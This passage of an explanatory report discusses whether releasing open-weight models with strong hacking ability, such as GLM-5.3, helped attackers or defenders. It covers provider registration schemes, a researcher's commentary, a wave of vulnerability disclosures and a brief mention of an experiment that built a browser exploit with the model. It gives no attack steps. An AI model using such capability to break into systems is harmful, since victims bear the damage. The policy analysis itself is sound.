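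A closed provider could have prevented part of the problem by approving the security team in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. But registration would not have kept the stolen passwords inside the company, and a small firm that has never been attacked may not think to register. Hugging Face managed with GLM-5.2, which AISI had found to be several months behind the best closed models at hacking. Its experience supports having a good open model available, but does not show that defenders needed the weights of one as capable as GLM-5.3.

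### What happened after the release

Anthropic's warning was partly a prediction, and events in the first weeks did not clearly confirm it. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early October that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with "little public evidence that much has changed". He thought that even an accidental release of Mythos in April would have sped up existing trends without causing a disaster.

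A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October" followed, along with more reports of hacking. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it and said that "fine" might have been the wrong word. He noted that emergency teams were under strain. He also pointed to an experiment in which Epoch AI, a research group, used GLM-5.3 to build a working attack on the Firefox browser. Finding the flaw was only one of several steps, since a criminal would still have had to get victims to a malicious website.

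Some security specialists think it is too late to argue about release. Uren (2026) wrote in June that the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand no longer expected to keep powerful hacking tools away from malicious users, and was telling organisations to prepare. Uren agreed, and the advice is sensible for a hospital or a bank, which has to defend itself against the models that already exist, but it does not settle what a developer should do with the next model.

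Black October cannot settle the question either, at least not yet. A disclosure means somebody found a flaw, often in order to fix it, and people use both closed and open models to find flaws. To blame GLM-5.3 for a particular break-in, investigators would need to know that the attacker used it. They can ask the provider of a closed model to search its logs, but if the attacker ran GLM-5.3 on private hardware, the only logs are the attacker's.
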